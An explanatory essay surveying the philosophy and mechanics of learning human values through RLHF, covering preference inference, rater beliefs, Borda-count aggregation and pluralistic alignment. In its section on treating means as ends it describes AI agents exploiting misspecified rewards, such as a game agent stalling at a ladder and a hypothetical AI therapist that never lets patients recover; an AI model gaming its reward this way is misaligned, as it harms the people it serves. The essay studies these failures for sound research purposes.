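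A more ambitious defence appeals to informed preferences, meaning what people would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. Someone with a hopeless business plan may choose a chatbot response that praises it, but she would prefer a warning if she knew the plan would fail. Her informed preference agrees with the value of honesty even though her immediate choice does not.

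Using informed preferences works well when someone has made a factual mistake, but less well when the person changes. She might take up a new way of life, or adapt to an oppressive situation until she no longer wants what it denies her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones, so more information does not determine which to follow. Informed preferences also lack the main advantage of ordinary ones, which is that they can be observed directly. Engineers would have to infer them, which requires some idea of the person's values.

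### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role. A general chatbot should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows what the user wants. It respects values that may conflict with the user's immediate request, leaves hard choices to the user, and may refuse to help harm other people.

They argue that RLHF already works more like this than its usual description suggests. Companies often ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they personally want. Suppose people tell a company that they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. They might still oppose building it once they considered the law and the interests of writers. Hausman's definition of preference applies to this overall view, which the company did not ask for.

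The proposal changes what counts as an error. When a rater picks a flattering answer because she likes it, her choice is correct data if the goal is to match her preference, but a mistake if the goal is honesty. The company can then correct the mistake or give her better instructions.

This approach still requires human judgement. Someone has to decide what a good assistant does, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate this, which raises problems about how to combine different views. The system must then learn the norms from examples and ratings, so a network could still learn to produce answers that only look honest to raters. Spizzirri adds that writing principles in words does not settle conflicts between them. For example, "Be helpful and harmless" does not specify which aim takes priority when the two conflict.

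### From what people value to what is right

Spizzirri also raises David Hume's objection that facts about what is the case cannot establish what ought to be. RLHF data consists entirely of facts about what people chose. According to Spizzirri, a rater's choice could express a deep moral commitment, a passing whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and no amount of further data about behaviour would settle which.

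Whether a rater acted on a commitment or a whim is a factual question, which researchers could often answer by asking her or watching what she does elsewhere. Hume's is-ought problem is separate, because even if researchers knew exactly what she valued, it would not follow that a chatbot ought to act on it.

The objection therefore leaves open the factual question of whether a policy has learned human values. It challenges the inference from "this chatbot reflects people's values" to "this chatbot behaves well". That inference needs another premise, which a developer can supply by stating openly that the system should do what these people favour. Spizzirri replies that developers tend to bring in such premises without saying so. For example, assuming that a person's values take the form of a utility function looks like a technical choice, but it commits the developer to a view about what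 values are.

Spizzirri objects only to specifications that stop changing, and grants that these are often adequate for bounded tools. The worry is that evaluative words shift in meaning as AI changes the world. For example, a developer might train an assistant to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. Years later, users might approve things only because they have become emotionally attached to the assistant, and it would be unclear whether this still counts as consent. Spizzirri doubts that new preference data would help, because people would still be using the old concepts. But the essay explains the new distinction in ordinary words, and developers could explain it to raters the same way, which would be the kind of continual revision Spizzirri recommends.

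### When the preferences themselves are bad

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have misdiagnosed the problem. They argue that many preferences would be bad targets even if they described people's values perfectly, and that a fair negotiation among people who hold harmful values might endorse those values. Kazeev and Phan would train AI for competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would let systems adapt to local views only within those limits.

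Their survey evidence includes a UNICEF estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment. They also report that roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through personal connections.

The first figure is about what people think is right, so it supports the argument. The second is weaker evidence, because people can say a practice is common without approving of it. Kazeev and Phan themselves describe such behaviour as a rational adaptation to bad institutions. Someone who uses a cousin's connections to get a job may wish nobody had to, in which case her choice is a poor guide to her values. This is closer to the problem Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described than to a new one.

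Kazeev and Phan respond to the objection that their standards are culturally specific by arguing that each can be checked against something other than popularity, such as whether a forecast comes true or a business plan succeeds. This helps with measurement, but it does not explain why accuracy should outrank, say, loyalty. They concede that relying on such benchmarks is itself a choice rooted in a tradition. They also defend their standards partly as what people aspire to on reflection, which is close to the informed preferences they set out to replace.

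Their main point holds despite these problems. Human values include cruel and unfair values as well as good ones, though the term sounds like praise. So even if a policy had learned what people really value, it would not follow that anyone should want to use it.

### Should people stop saying "human values"?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, argues that the phrase causes too much confusion. The phrase blurs what people want with what is morally good, and it leaves unclear whether "human" refers to the speaker, most people, or people as they would be after long reflection. It can also carry an unstated assumption that everyone would eventually agree. The post suggests saying "someone's preferences" or "moral goodness", whichever is meant.

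One commenter defended the ambiguity as useful. He wrote that newcomers to alignment discussions rush to argue about which values an AI should have, when the harder problem is how to give an AI any chosen goal at all. In his view, a vague phrase lets each reader assume the goal they prefer and turn to that problem. He also uses "values" as a placeholder for something in human minds that he can't yet define but thinks is different from preferences, goals and morality.

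The author replied that readers would not know this was the intention, and proposed "alignment target" or "developer's goal" instead. The commenter agreed that these were often better, but not when he was discussing people rather than AI. Another commenter thought the suggested replacements were just as ambiguous. "Someone's preferences" could mean what she wants now or what she would want after years of thought.

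Using "human values" as a placeholder makes sense in research on how to give an AI a goal, where the particular goal may not matter yet. It works less well in an announcement that a chatbot has learned human values. If each reader can fill in a different meaning, no test of the chatbot could show that the announcement was false.

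## Can a person's values be read off their choices?

Suppose a person's values were just her preferences, and a utility function, which gives each option a number for how good she thinks it is, represented them perfectly. A company that wanted to train a policy on her values would still see only her choices. To infer her utilities from her choices, it would need a theory of how she chooses, including how she makes mistakes, and the choices alone do not show which theory is right.

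### The standard model of noisy choice

Researchers usually assume that people are "Boltzmann-rational". On this model, the probability that a person chooses option c is

P(c) proportional to exp(b U(c))

where U(c) is the option's utility and b is a "rationality parameter". (This b describes the person. It is not the penalty setting from the formula for the best policy, although the two formulas have a similar shape.) With two options and b set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If b is 0, the person chooses at random, and as b grows she comes closer to always picking the better option.

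Her choices reveal only the product of b and the utility difference. A careless person who strongly prefers cake to salad and a careful person who slightly prefers cake can both pick cake 88 percent of the time. Standard methods hold b fixed, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), so they model every departure from a person's true preferences as uniform random noise.

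The model therefore allows only random mistakes, which become rarer as they become more serious. It also makes odd predictions when options resemble each other. Someone who likes cake and salad equally should pick each half the time. If a waiter adds a second, identical slice of cake, the model gives each of the three plates a one-third chance, so it predicts that she will now choose cake two times in three. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge the model's usefulness and appealing mathematical properties, but they want researchers to look for alternatives.

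Real mistakes often have a pattern. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead. She walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one is beyond her horizon. A program that assumes Boltzmann noise infers that the distant reward cannot be much better. In these simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the program's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did, and some kinds even made a person's goals easier to infer when the program accounted for them.

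Estimating b from the data helps, but *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that this could not always capture a systematic bias. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that researchers cannot use a model to infer people's goals from their behavior if the model cannot explain that behavior when the goals are already known.

Economists use the same formula but explain it differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a person who always picks what is best for her, but whose reasons are partly hidden from the observer. If the hidden reasons follow a particular probability distribution, her choices fit the Boltzmann formula exactly. Someone who picks salad 27 percent of the time may have had a large lunch on those days. An assistant that treated the salads as mistakes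 would try to correct them, while one that accepted the economists' explanation would leave her alone, even though both fit the data equally well.

Inferring preferences from choices can still produce useful systems. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used those preferences to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24 percent. But route choice is a favourable case, because most travellers know roughly what they want from a journey and have had plenty of practice.

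### Three explanations for choosing cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming how rational someone is. They described a person by a reward function and a "planner", which covers everything that turns her goals into actions, including her biases. Suppose a woman chooses cake over salad. At least three combinations explain this:

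| What she wants | How she chooses | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | She always picks what she wants most | Cake |
| Salad | She always picks what she wants least | Cake |
| Neither | She has a fixed habit of taking cake | Cake |

The same construction works for all of her choices. Given a complete list of what she would do in every situation, we can define a reward of 1 for doing what is on the list and 0 for anything else. A perfectly rational person with this reward would behave exactly as she does, much as any trained policy is optimal for some implicit reward. A perfectly anti-rational person, who minimises reward, would behave the same way if the sign of the reward were reversed. A planner that ignores the reward and follows the list would also produce this behaviour, whatever the reward is.

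Watching her for longer would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows everything she would do. The problem is worse than the familiar ambiguities in inferring rewards. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves both her behaviour and her preferences unchanged, so nobody needs to know which version is correct.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange ones, because they are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function must reproduce the woman's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The strange explanations need only a few more lines than that program. One of them adds little beyond an instruction to return 1 if the action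 is what she would do and 0 otherwise.

The intuitive explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her, including why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it. Even if they are wrong, an explanation and its exact opposite differ only by two minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to tell loving cake from hating it. The result holds for programming languages that can express basic operations briefly, but not for every language, since someone could design one in which the intuitive explanation is a single character.

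The forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives an example in which the observer can even read the agent's program. A machine keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, which makes it press a second button instead. Pressing the switch again changes it back. The same program fits three interpretations of what the switch does. The switch might override the machine's wish to press the first button, as coercive brain surgery would. It might free the machine to do what it wanted all along, like a release from tiresome social obligations. Or it might change which button the machine enjoys pressing.

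Nobody seriously believes that the woman hates cake, but the same problem arises in cases where people disagree. Suppose someone watches videos on her phone until two in the morning. She may value the videos more than sleep, or she may want to sleep and have trouble stopping. A recommendation system built on the first explanation would offer her another video, and one built on the second would suggest going to bed.

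### What restores an answer

People constantly judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, a designer could assume that if someone calmly regrets staying up late, staying up was a mistake. This has to be an assumption because expressing regret is also behaviour, and the perfectly anti-rational explanation can account for it too.

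Examining how a person's brain produces a choice may help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to call. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose. If the algorithm in her brain estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above one half, she would seem to want money. If it estimated the chance from Bob's manner and called when it was below one half, she would seem to want Bob to win. But this reasoning works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and the quantities in a real brain aren't labelled.

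How much an observer can learn about a person's values from her choices depends on what the observer assumes about her mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied someone who is still discovering what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. They prove that if her average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, is assumed to shrink towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best, but no method can reliably recover how good all the options are. For example, if she only watches thrillers, the observer can't tell from her choices whether she would prefer a comedy or a western.

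The other assumption is that she comes to choose according to the Boltzmann formula, with a known b. The observer can then recover the rewards themselves, apart from an arbitrary baseline, because how often she makes mistakes depends on how far apart the options' rewards are.

Some ambiguity remains even when an expert's choices fit the model exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that her behaviour determines her reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, an observer can add a bonus for arriving in a situation and subtract it when she leaves, without changing what she should do. Watching her in other environments can narrow the possibilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies, but that optimising the learned reward is not the same as measuring how well off people are.

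### Belief and desire

Even a perfectly rational person's choices depend on both what she wants and what she believes. Imagine Anna has to decide whether to carry her furniture upstairs before a storm. The table gives two descriptions of her.

| Chance of a flood | Benefit of moving it if there is a flood | Cost of moving it if there is not | Chance × benefit | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
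| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

One Anna thinks a flood is unlikely but would be devastated by it, while the other thinks a flood is as likely as not but cares less about the furniture. Both move the furniture. They also respond to new evidence in the same way. If a forecast arrives that is three times as likely before a dry night as before a flood, the balance between moving the furniture and leaving it becomes 1 against 2.7 for both, so both leave it where it is.

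An observer could offer Anna a bet that pays out if there is a flood. If she thinks the chance of a flood is 0.1, she should accept only odds of at least nine to one. But she would want the same odds if she thought the chance was 0.5 and money was worth only a ninth as much to her in a flood. To infer her beliefs from her bets, the observer has to assume that money is worth the same to her whether or not there is a flood.

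The trade-off is more general in a decision theory developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Abram Demski, then a researcher with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains it geometrically in *probability is real and value is complex*. He draws each event as an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is the event's probability and whose vertical coordinate is its probability times its value, so the arrow's slope is the value. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle, called a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, changes the probabilities and values but keeps the values in the same order, as long as no arrow passes the vertical.

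Demski's example is a traveller choosing between two paths without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. Rotating by 30 degrees and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives:

| Outcome | Original probability | Original value | New probability | New value |
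|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Going left was originally worth 0.25 on average and going right −0.25. Afterwards they are worth 0.97 and 0.29, so she still goes left. But she now seems quite content with the swamp, and she treats her own choice as evidence about the world. The probability that she is in Left World is 25 percent if she goes left and 69 percent if she goes right.

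Commenters doubted that this was more than a mathematical trick, and Demski agreed that the link between her choice and the world was weird. Other sets of axioms, such as those of the statistician Leonard Savage, rule out the rotation, though Demski considers this cheating. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) confirm in *Notes to Decision Theory* that preferences do not determine a single probability function in Jeffrey's theory. An observer could also ask Anna how likely she thinks a flood is, which works if she knows what she believes and answers honestly.

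### What raters believe about the system

Beliefs also affect the choices that companies collect for RLHF. Imagine a rater comparing two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along a cliff, and in the other, it takes a longer, safer road. If she thinks the car drives very well, she may prefer the short road. If the finished car drives poorly, her choice will have taught it to drive near a cliff. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a model in which raters judge an action by what they expect this particular system to do next, rather than by what a perfect one would do.

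To test whether such beliefs matter, they randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips from the driving simulator. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and riskier than the other.

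Participants who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This is the probability that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second, minus the probability that they score lower. The control group did not differ significantly from either other group.

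Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups started with different values, so this is fairly good evidence that beliefs alone can change the recorded preferences. But it is one study with 46 people in each group. The researchers recruited 259 participants, kept only 146 after attention checks and other filters, then removed eight at random to make the groups equal in size. They also analysed only the answers that participants were extremely confident about, and the videos could have affected which answers those were, as well as what people preferred.

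In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues generated the preferences by computer and varied both the agent's skill and the skill that the simulated rater assumed it had. An agent that made no mistakes scored 7.92 when the rater assumed it was perfect, but 3.47 when the rater assumed it moved at random half the time. Agents usually scored highest when the rater's assumption was accurate, but one that moved at random 10 percent of the time scored higher with a rater who thought it was perfect (3.11) than with one who knew the truth (1.47).

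Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the current system behaves before asking for their preferences. This would make the raters' beliefs more accurate, but a company could also steer their choices by showing only flattering examples, so the researchers advise picking representative ones.

### Vegetables for taste or for health

A choice can also fail to show whether someone wants a thing for its own sake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

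In reinforcement learning terms, her enjoyment is a reward and her expected future health belongs to the value function. People comparing short clips care about where each clip is heading as well as the rewards within it, but the standard method for learning from their comparisons assumes they judge only the rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge each by its prospects, this method learns the value function and treats it as the reward. The system is then rewarded for being in a promising position, whether or not a good outcome follows.

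This can go wrong, as their example shows, even though a promising position usually leads somewhere good. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that an agent starts in a state where it earns nothing and each attempt to leave succeeds one time in a hundred. It then passes through an intermediate state, which has a reward of -1, and reaches the goal, which has a reward of 100, before returning to the start. A round trip takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

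Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1, because people approved when the agent reached it. Staying there earns a learned reward of 1 per step, while the round trip earns 101 over 102 steps, or 0.99 per step. The agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays in the intermediate state forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment, even though the learned reward for the goal was correct.

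The problem arises when the real goal is hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stopped at the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist treating obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. An AI rewarded for each short success might never move on to longer periods, since a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward.

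The formal result covers only the three-state example, and a responsible company would notice a therapist whose patients never improved. The danger is also smaller for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, because it has little opportunity to repeat a useful step. Marklund and colleagues worry that fixing each case separately would leave others undiscovered. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), describes a more general remedy, which scores each clip by the rewards within it plus a separate estimate of its final position's value. Engineers infer both from people's choices. This helps only as far as it separates the two accurately, and in the three-state example even a small error can still cause the problem.

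### Aiming at the policy a person would want

If beliefs and desires are so hard to separate, perhaps an AI system does not need to separate them. Demski proposed this in 2018 in *Policy Alignment*. A "value-learning" system works out a person's utility function and maximises it according to the system's own beliefs. Demski's alternative takes the action that the person would expect to be best, using her beliefs as well as her utilities:

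Value learning: maximise E_AI[ U_human | the system takes action a ]

Policy alignment: maximise E_human[ U_human | the system takes action a ]

E_AI and E_human are averages over what might happen, weighted by the system's beliefs and the person's beliefs respectively. A Jeffrey-Bolker rotation changes the probabilities and utilities attributed to a person without changing which actions she prefers, so the system can follow her preferences without knowing which part of them comes from her beliefs and which from her values.

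The two approaches lead to different actions when the system and the people it serves have very different prior beliefs. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it works and −10 if it fails. The system thinks the plan has a 90 percent chance of working, so it expects a gain of 8. The people think the chance is 20 percent, so they expect a loss of 6. There is no time to test who is right. A value-learning system carries out the plan, while a policy-aligned one does not. Demski thinks the policy-aligned system is right, since people have no good reason to trust a system just because it is confident.

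One commenter replied that this describes an agent that is bad at optimising, and that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if it cannot explain how it knows them. Demski answered that the person will approve of the AI's buying tickets if she thinks its beliefs about lotteries are reliable, but has good reason not to want it to act on them if she thinks they are unreliable. In Demski's view, even a system with perfectly accurate beliefs would have to explain why they were right, because people might otherwise reasonably think it overconfident and want to shut it down. The commenter would have been happy with a system that had the true utility function and perfectly accurate beliefs, even if it could not justify itself to anyone, but doubted that such a system was practical.

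The commenter also objected that a system limited to what people would approve of might never do better than people. Another said the whole point of a smarter assistant is that it can achieve things its owner would never have thought of. Demski replied that the system could search through far more plans than a person could, and could use any method whose results the owner trusted more than her own judgement. This recovers much of the benefit, but only if she trusts the right methods, and Demski conceded that people could easily trust the wrong ones. The system could also explain a plan until she approved of it, but then it would be influencing the judgement it was supposed to follow.

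Policy alignment does not avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised either. People have confused beliefs as well as confused desires, and Demski accepts that the system would still have to decide which to treat as mistakes. One commenter suggested, as a compromise, that the system act on its own beliefs but ask for clarification when its plan differs too much from what people would approve of. That would often be sensible, but it would not help in Demski's example, where there is no time to settle the disagreement.

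## What does a reward model learn from its raters?

A reward model combines many people's choices into one score, so what it learns depends on who those people were and how the fitting procedure handles their disagreements. Engineers build the reward model from a language model that the raters had no part in making, and that starting model also affects what the reward model learns.

### Whose judgements go in

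*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) claims to match InstructGPT to the preferences of one group, mostly its labellers and the researchers who built it, not to human values in general.

"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" used ratings from about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI chose people who did well on a screening test that included spotting harmful answers. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote their instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who were not typical users, since most had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

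The labellers' instructions also changed between stages. For the training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first, even if the user asked for something harmful. For the final evaluations, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The same labeller could therefore pick one answer for training and the other for evaluation, even if her own views stayed the same.

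Two contractors who compared the same answers agreed about 73 percent of the time. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data rarely show where a second contractor would have disagreed.

Smart and colleagues found that 91 percent of the papers they reviewed named no particular group whose values a model should follow. But the choice of group matters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries whose preferences about chatbots varied with the person and the context. It also cites later work in which changing the raters' demographic mix, or the method of handling their disagreements, changed how the trained model behaved.

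### What the comparisons are about

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which values preference datasets contain. They drew up seven categories from a review of journals in philosophy and related fields, and five researchers used these to sort 6,501 items from a public Anthropic dataset. The researchers agreed closely on a trial batch of 200 items (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). About 37 percent of the items fell under information seeking and 31 percent under wisdom and knowledge, but only 3 percent under justice and rights.

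They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset and two others. When people checked 500 of its results, 84 percent were right. In the Anthropic data, the classifier handled the answers that raters chose and the ones they rejected separately:

| Category | Share of chosen items | Share of rejected items |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
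| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

A reward model learns from the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and the two barely differ in these figures. The categories mostly describe the subject of a conversation, which both answers share. For example, the annotators filed under wisdom and knowledge a question about which branch of the military is largest, and it would belong there whichever answer the rater picked. In a second dataset, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, Obi and colleagues classified each question together with the first of its two answers, whether or not raters had preferred it. The audit is therefore weak evidence about what raters value.

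The study by Obi and colleagues is better evidence about where comparisons are scarce. The justice category contains about 3,000 comparisons in the Anthropic data, on subjects as different as slavery and hitting a dog, and about eight of the 19,578 WebGPT items. On such subjects, a reward model has to rely heavily on what it learned elsewhere. The study also found offensive answers among the chosen ones, including a joke about renaming women in reply to a question about making society less beneficial to them. But the rater had to pick one of two answers, and the other may have been worse.

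### How one score settles a disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she was following. They proved that when engineers fit one score to comparisons with hidden context, the score ranks the answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer picked at random.

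Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. If the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that an answer wins less often on average than it really does, raising its score improves the fit. If the formula predicts too many wins, lowering the score does. The best fit is therefore the one where, for every answer y,

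average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average over rivals z of the share of raters who prefer y to z

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

Suppose a user asks whether to lend his brother money. Answer A advises against it, B sets out the considerations on both sides, and C advises him to lend it. Fifty-five percent of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers 55 percent of the time. B beats A only 45 percent of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 72.5 percent. C averages 22.5 percent. B therefore gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B.

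The fitted scores are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The table compares the raters' preferences with the reward model's predictions.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Each answer's average is right, but all three individual predictions are wrong, and the first is wrong even in direction. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data and honest raters. If the reference model gave the three answers equally often, the best policy for these scores would give B 55 percent of the time with a penalty coefficient of 1, and more than 99 percent of the time with a coefficient of 0.1.

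This result is not obviously bad, since nobody ranks B last, while 45 percent of raters rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues put it, Borda count favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support. The classic complaint is that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. InstructGPT did hedge too much on simple questions, but Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility.

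### Other procedures, other winners

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model, and discard how the votes were split. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A now wins. The raters and their opinions are the same as before, and an engineer might regard taking the majority vote as tidying up the data.

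Having a single rater label each pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF then respects majorities, because there is no disagreement within a pair to average. But each "majority" is one person's choice, and in the example that person has a 45 percent chance of picking B over A. A real network also learns from many similar prompts judged by different people, which probably restores some of the averaging.

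Real reward models cannot fit an arbitrary score to each answer, so they may not follow Borda count exactly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that they can still contradict majorities. When the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, it can rank one answer above another that most raters prefer, even if raters compare every pair equally often.

Some researchers would not use a single score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example like the one above, in which three people out of five put blue first among three colours but red gets the highest Borda count. It proposes a maximal lottery, which picks answers at random with probabilities chosen so that no other answer would be preferred to the one drawn more than half the time. In the lending example, the lottery would always pick A, which follows the majority's preference but gives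 the 45 percent who like A least their last choice every time.

The result under Borda count also depends on which answers are in the pool. Without C, A would beat B by 55 to 45. Halpern and colleagues stress near-duplicates, because a language model asked for several answers often writes the same one in different words. If the pool contains B, C and nine paraphrases of A, and raters split evenly between the paraphrases, each version of A wins 51 percent of its comparisons on average and B wins 50.5 percent. A then ranks first, even though nobody has changed their opinion about lending money.

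Raters could exploit the rule too. If the 55 percent who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would be 55 percent for A, 50 for C and 45 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A contractor paid by the task has little to gain from misreporting, but an organised group of users clicking feedback buttons might benefit.

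### How much people care

Comparisons do not record how strongly people feel, so a majority's mild preference can outweigh a minority's urgent need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less.

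Suppose 80 percent of students are well off and lose 1 point each from reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 50 points each. Mentioning the grant is worth 9.2 points per student on average, but four in five students vote against it, so the fitted score is lower for responses that mention it.

The score does rank answers by their average value in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens when hidden context causes the same spread of opinion around every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. They also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone. Asking people to rate how good each answer is would avoid the problem in principle, if they all used the scale in the same way. But, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, giving extra weight to strong feelings could let a few people with extreme preferences decide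 the outcome.

### Learning a spread of scores

The proposed remedy is to have the reward model give a probability for each score an answer might receive. An answer that everyone finds mediocre and one that half the raters love and half hate might have the same average score, but the second would have a much wider spread. Researchers can also estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves (written r²) and attribute the rest to hidden context.

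They tested this on the Anthropic dataset, in which raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. It had detected that the combined data followed two standards, without labels showing which standard applied to each pair.

They also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Here, an answer's "cautious" score is the first percentile of its range, near the bottom.

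| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the decision to be cautious, not from learning the range alone. That decision is a value judgement, since it lets the harshest raters nearly veto an answer. Such caution is more suitable for weapon-making instructions than for advice about contested moral questions. The test covered only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

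Comparisons do not fully determine the range either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every average and spread by ten leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by adding two rough labels to each answer, recording whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one.

Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1, and that 84 percent of judgements put an answer above the low bar and 50 percent put it above the high one. If the scores follow a bell curve, their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 1. If only 69 percent had put the answer above the low bar, the average would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2, which means more disagreement. The method improved results on four datasets in which raters' preferences diverge. However, Fang and colleagues generated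 the rough labels automatically, from other reward models' scores or ratings by judges such as language models, so the missing information about people's judgements was not always collected from human raters.

### Keeping more than one view

Even when a reward model represents disagreement, it doesn't settle how the chatbot should handle it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims in the research on this question. In the lending example, a chatbot designed for Overton pluralism would present the range of views people hold. Under steerable pluralism, it would answer from a perspective the user specified, such as one that puts family loyalty first. Under distributional pluralism, it would give each answer as often as people favour it, so it would answer A 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent.

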